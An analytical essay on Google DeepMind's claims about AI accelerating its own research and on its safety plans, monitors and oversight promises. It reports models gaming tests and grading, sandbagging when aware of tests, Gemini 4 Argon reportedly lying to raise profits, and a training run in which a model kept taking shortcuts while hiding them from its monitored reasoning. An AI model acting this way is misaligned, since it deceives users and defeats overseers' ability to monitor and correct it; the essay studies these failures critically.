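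It is unclear why Google found no significant acceleration a few weeks before METR found a doubling at Anthropic. Anthropic may get more out of AI in its research, or the two assessments may have measured different things. More detailed figures from Google would help explain the difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the day before Kavukcuoglu's podcast interview, covers the company's use of agents relative to the cost of human labour, how its researchers spend their time, and how many experiments they run. It also tracks the capability of the resulting models, which matters most for a claim like Kavukcuoglu's.

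### Whether the acceleration could run away

A one-off doubling of research speed would bring AGI closer, but people who expect a sudden leap usually expect each generation of AI to shorten the wait for the next. Cotra argues that if acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz similarly writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) perhaps less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

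Another illustration shows what has to be true for such a leap. Suppose that a new generation takes six months, and that each one makes research fast enough to cut the next wait by 20%. The waits are then 6 months, 4.8, 3.84 and so on, and they add up to

6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months,

however many generations there are. Taken literally, this means endless progress within two and a half years, which is why people call such growth an explosion.

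If the easy discoveries run out and each generation needs 25% more research than the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and a new generation still takes six months. Delays that AI cannot shorten would also prevent an explosion. If two of the six months were taken up by a training run and safety tests of fixed length, the time between generations could never fall below two months.

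Whether AI research keeps speeding itself up depends on how quickly the research gets harder and how much of it has to wait for things other than thought. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against an early slowdown. But it studied a period in which people still directed most of the work, and a bottleneck that barely slows research at twice the old speed could slow it a great deal at ten times. The forecasts of a leap within a year extrapolate from a short and uncertain trend.

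Kavukcuoglu is more cautious when he says that the full loop is still far off, but in the published accounts he gave no number of years. "Far" may describe how much work remains, which could take less time than it seems if AI does more of it. His own forecast in May was, if anything, too slow. He expected that within a year the team would be on the path to models that improve Gemini, and six months later he said that agents were already running experiments.

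## Safety as part of model design, and Google's record

Kavukcuoglu compared building AI models to building aircraft and bridges in a late 2024 episode of "AI That Means Business", a podcast from the part of the *Wall Street Journal* that produces content for advertisers. *Building AI that benefits humanity* (Mai, 2024), an article published on 4 December by a marketing manager at Google Cloud, quotes him as saying that engineers don't think about the safety of such things afterwards: "We design them to be safe from the beginning." He said that AI was in its early days, but that the main principle his laboratory was trying to keep in mind was "that safety is at the core of model development".

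In the November 2025 conversation with Kilpatrick, Kavukcuoglu was more practical and described safety checks that run alongside capability checks before a release. Google (2026) uses similar language, describing systems "developed and deployed responsibly from the start".

Building safety into a language model could mean leaving dangerous material out of the training data or rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests. Developers can also add safeguards around a finished model. Google does both. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes safety measures in training, safeguards while the model is answering, monitoring of accounts after launch, and special access for trusted users.

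### How far the comparison with bridges holds

A structural engineer designing a bridge can calculate most of what determines its safety before construction starts. Traffic, wind and the bridge's own weight put predictable forces on each part, and laboratory tests show how much force the materials can take. The engineer then adds a margin. A part that can bear 200 tonnes but will carry at most 100 has a safety factor of 2. Building codes set minimum standards, and an outside inspector can keep the bridge closed.

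AI developers have no comparable calculation. A neural network acquires its behaviour in training, and developers learn how it behaves by testing it for the failures they have thought of. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. Developers read that text to catch bad behaviour, so a model that can control it may be harder to supervise. Outsiders didn't know about this ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

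Unlike a bridge, a model may also work out that it is being tested and behave differently. In its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google's safety report on Argon covers awareness of tests and deliberate underperformance.

Outside inspectors have less power over AI. Independent testers examined Argon for those risks, as well as for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes two councils within the company, one that recommends safety measures for AGI and another that reviews projects against Google's AI principles. Both seem to be advisory, and neither, as described there, has an inspector's power to keep something closed.

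The early history of bridges is a better comparison. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, because its designers had not understood how wind could twist such a light, flexible deck. If AI is at a similar stage, Kavukcuoglu's principle is a reasonable aim, but nobody can yet carry it out as a bridge engineer would. The principle is also in tension with his view that developers learn about important failures from users, since engineers would not open a bridge to find out which parts were weak.

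### Google's plan for AGI

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page Google DeepMind paper from April 2025, divides the dangers into four areas. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example in a cyberattack. Misalignment means that the AI system itself pursues something its developers did not intend. Dragan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that, when asked for cinema tickets, hacks the booking system to get seats already taken by other people. Mistakes are unexpected failures caused by flaws in design or training. Structural risks come from conflicting incentives among people, companies, countries or AI systems, even if no single one is at fault.

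The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It mostly leaves out competition between AI companies, a structural risk, although that competition bears directly on Kavukcuoglu's job of keeping Google's models ahead of its rivals'.

Google plans two defences against misalignment, one in training and one in use, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030*. Training can only reward good behaviour if somebody can recognise it, which gets harder as AI becomes more capable. Even Go experts did not see how good AlphaGo's Move 37 was when the program played it. The researchers propose amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI. For instance, one system can criticise another's answer in a debate while a person judges the arguments. The researchers hope that people can then recognise flaws they would not have found on their own.

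Another technique, Myopic Optimization with Nonmyopic Approval (MONA), limits the plans that a model can learn. Deep Q-Network valued a move by the points it earned plus the later points it could lead to. Training of that kind can produce a long strategy that nobody foresaw, including a dishonest one. MONA replaces the later points with an overseer's judgement of the step:

ordinary training: r + γ · (value of what follows)

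MONA: r + (overseer's approval of the step)

When a model writes the tests for a program and then the program itself, ordinary training can teach it to write easy tests, because they lead to a high score later. Under MONA, the later score doesn't count towards the choice of tests, so the model does best by writing tests that the overseer thinks are good. However, the model also can't learn strategies whose value the overseer fails to see, which might well include Move 37.

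The second line of defence is meant to work even if training has failed. Another AI system, called a monitor, watches for harmful actions and should block uncertain cases or pass them on for review. Ordinary computer security limits the damage from anything the monitor misses. Engineers similarly design bridges to stay standing if one part breaks.

But backups only help much if they fail for different reasons. If training leaves a dangerous flaw in one model in ten, and a monitor independently misses one such flaw in ten, then one model in a hundred has a dangerous flaw that goes undetected. If the monitor shares the model's blind spot, the figure could stay near one in ten.

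In *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, Nolan quotes two critics. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on risks from AI, called DeepMind's paper an "admirable effort" but said that much more was needed. He considers superhuman AI systems inherently unpredictable and thinks that developers are "far closer to building them than to understanding how to control them". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that AGI is too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. A Google spokesperson answered that the safety measures work for more than one definition of AGI. That is a fair answer to Khlaaf, since a monitor that catches a hacking attempt is useful however AGI is defined.

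Aguirre's objection is harder to meet. Google's researchers could say that control does not require full understanding, because people can restrict and monitor a system they cannot predict. They also assume that AI will not make large sudden jumps in ability for a given increase in computing power and research effort, so people should get some warning about each model from the one before it. This works reasonably well while progress is slow enough for testing. But if AI speeds up research, many small steps could come faster than researchers can examine them, and Aguirre mentioned rapid self-improvement. Publishing the plan at least lets outsiders look for such gaps, and the otherwise critical review *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* credits the company for that.

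### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* turns part of this plan into company policy. For each severe harm, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause it and the smallest set of abilities the model would need. That set is a critical capability level. Without countermeasures, a model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The countermeasures can be stronger protection against theft of the model or limits on what it will do for users.

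Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* groups weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under misuse, and puts AI research in the same part as misalignment. The 2025 versions had two levels for AI research. A model reaches one if its use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost as the people.

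Faster research could cause harm indirectly, because AI's abilities could outgrow the methods for controlling them, or a misaligned model could influence the design of its successor. Either could happen before the model is released to the public. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore extended its safety reviews for models that reach advanced levels of AI research ability to cover large-scale use inside the company. In these reviews, staff must show in detail that they have reduced the risks to a manageable level. Agents already run experiments for future versions of Gemini, and a rule that applied only at launch would not have covered agents like these.

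A threshold based on the rate of progress is difficult to apply in time, because a laboratory may need months of results to see that it has sped up, and by then it has already passed the threshold. Anthropic's comparable threshold helps by also counting progress that the company expects. In October 2026, Google found no significant acceleration, which suggests that it did not think it had reached the level for faster progress. A few weeks later, Kavukcuoglu said that self-improvement was a major factor in Gemini's gains. If he was right, Google may be closer to that level than its finding implied.

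### The promise of human oversight

In the *Financial Times* interview of 29 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu said that Google would never completely give up human oversight. His reason, according to the Taiwanese news report *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), was to prevent systems more capable than humans from getting out of control. He also said that Google's long-term goal is still to be the first to achieve AGI.

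The promise rules out little besides the full self-improvement loop. Google could keep the promise by having one person approve each new generation after agents had designed, trained and tested it. Published accounts of the interview do not specify which decisions people would keep, whether an overseer could stop a training run, or whether outsiders could check that Google was keeping the promise.

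The promise is easy for Google to keep at present, because most of its code changes still need repeated human input. It will be harder to keep when agents no longer need that help and human checks only slow them down. By the formula in the previous section, if people keep a tenth of the work and do it at today's speed, research can go at most ten times as fast as today, however good the AI becomes. A rival that automated that last tenth would have no such limit. Google would then have to choose between meaningful oversight and its goal of being first, and in public accounts of the interview Kavukcuoglu does not say which it would choose.

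Overseers also have to understand what they are approving. Approval from a researcher who can't tell whether a proposed model is safe gives little protection. The promise therefore depends on how well methods for amplified oversight work, and developing them is still a research problem.

His reason for the promise shows that he takes loss of control seriously. His colleagues were blunter in the 2025 paper, calling risks "that permanently destroy humanity" clear examples of severe harm. But a promise about Google's behavior is not a position on regulation or an industry-wide pause in AI development.

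### Late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety results. Kavukcuoglu, then chief technology officer, had announced the model. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google appeared to have broken promises to governments by not publishing the card. Under a G7 code of conduct, developers should publicly report their systems' capabilities and limitations. Google had also promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its risk assessments and their results.

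A Google DeepMind spokesperson answered that the company had tested the model before release. A week later Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it said it would release a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote an AI governance expert who called the model card "meager" and "worrisome". PauseAI goes further in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, arguing that the release broke the Seoul promises, though PauseAI campaigns for a halt to AI development and is not neutral.

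Google's answer addressed whether it had tested the model, but the complaint was that nobody outside the company could see the results. Calling the model a preview is also a weak defense, because the public was already using it. The delay probably did little direct harm, since Google later reported that 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical capability level. But at the time, users had only the company's word for that.

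Google handled Gemini 4 Argon better. Kavukcuoglu announced *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google gave it to cybersecurity defenders first, according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026). A model that finds security holes can also help attackers, so a head start gives defenders time to repair the holes. Faisal dates the model's release to 13 October, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for the model's card. The safety report is more than 90 pages long.

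However, Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear that the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to spot threats. If safety belongs in a model's design, the people responsible for it need to be close to the designers. Distance could in principle make reviewers more independent, but global affairs is still part of Google.

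### Models that cheat

Some evidence on Google's models concerns cheating, where a model gets a good result in a way its developers or users did not want. Two days after the Argon announcement, Magalhães (2026) reported in *IA caloteira* that a laboratory had caught the model refusing refunds and lying to increase its profits. Cheating during training is a particular problem because training rewards it. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) warns that rewards a model can game may reinforce misaligned behaviour and make it spread to other situations.

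Google found out by accident how penalizing a model for taking shortcuts can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts, or by taking them without writing about them.

According to the safety report results that Cheng quotes, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions accurately reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned grew from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who looked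 only at the reasoning would have seen a big improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them as often.

The run was small, no released model came from it, and Google published it to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. It still clearly shows the two lines of defence failing together, because a mistake in training made the model harder to monitor. It also gives some support to Kavukcuoglu's view that safety is a matter of design, since one detail of the training changed how openly the model cheated. But Dragan and Popa report that Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.
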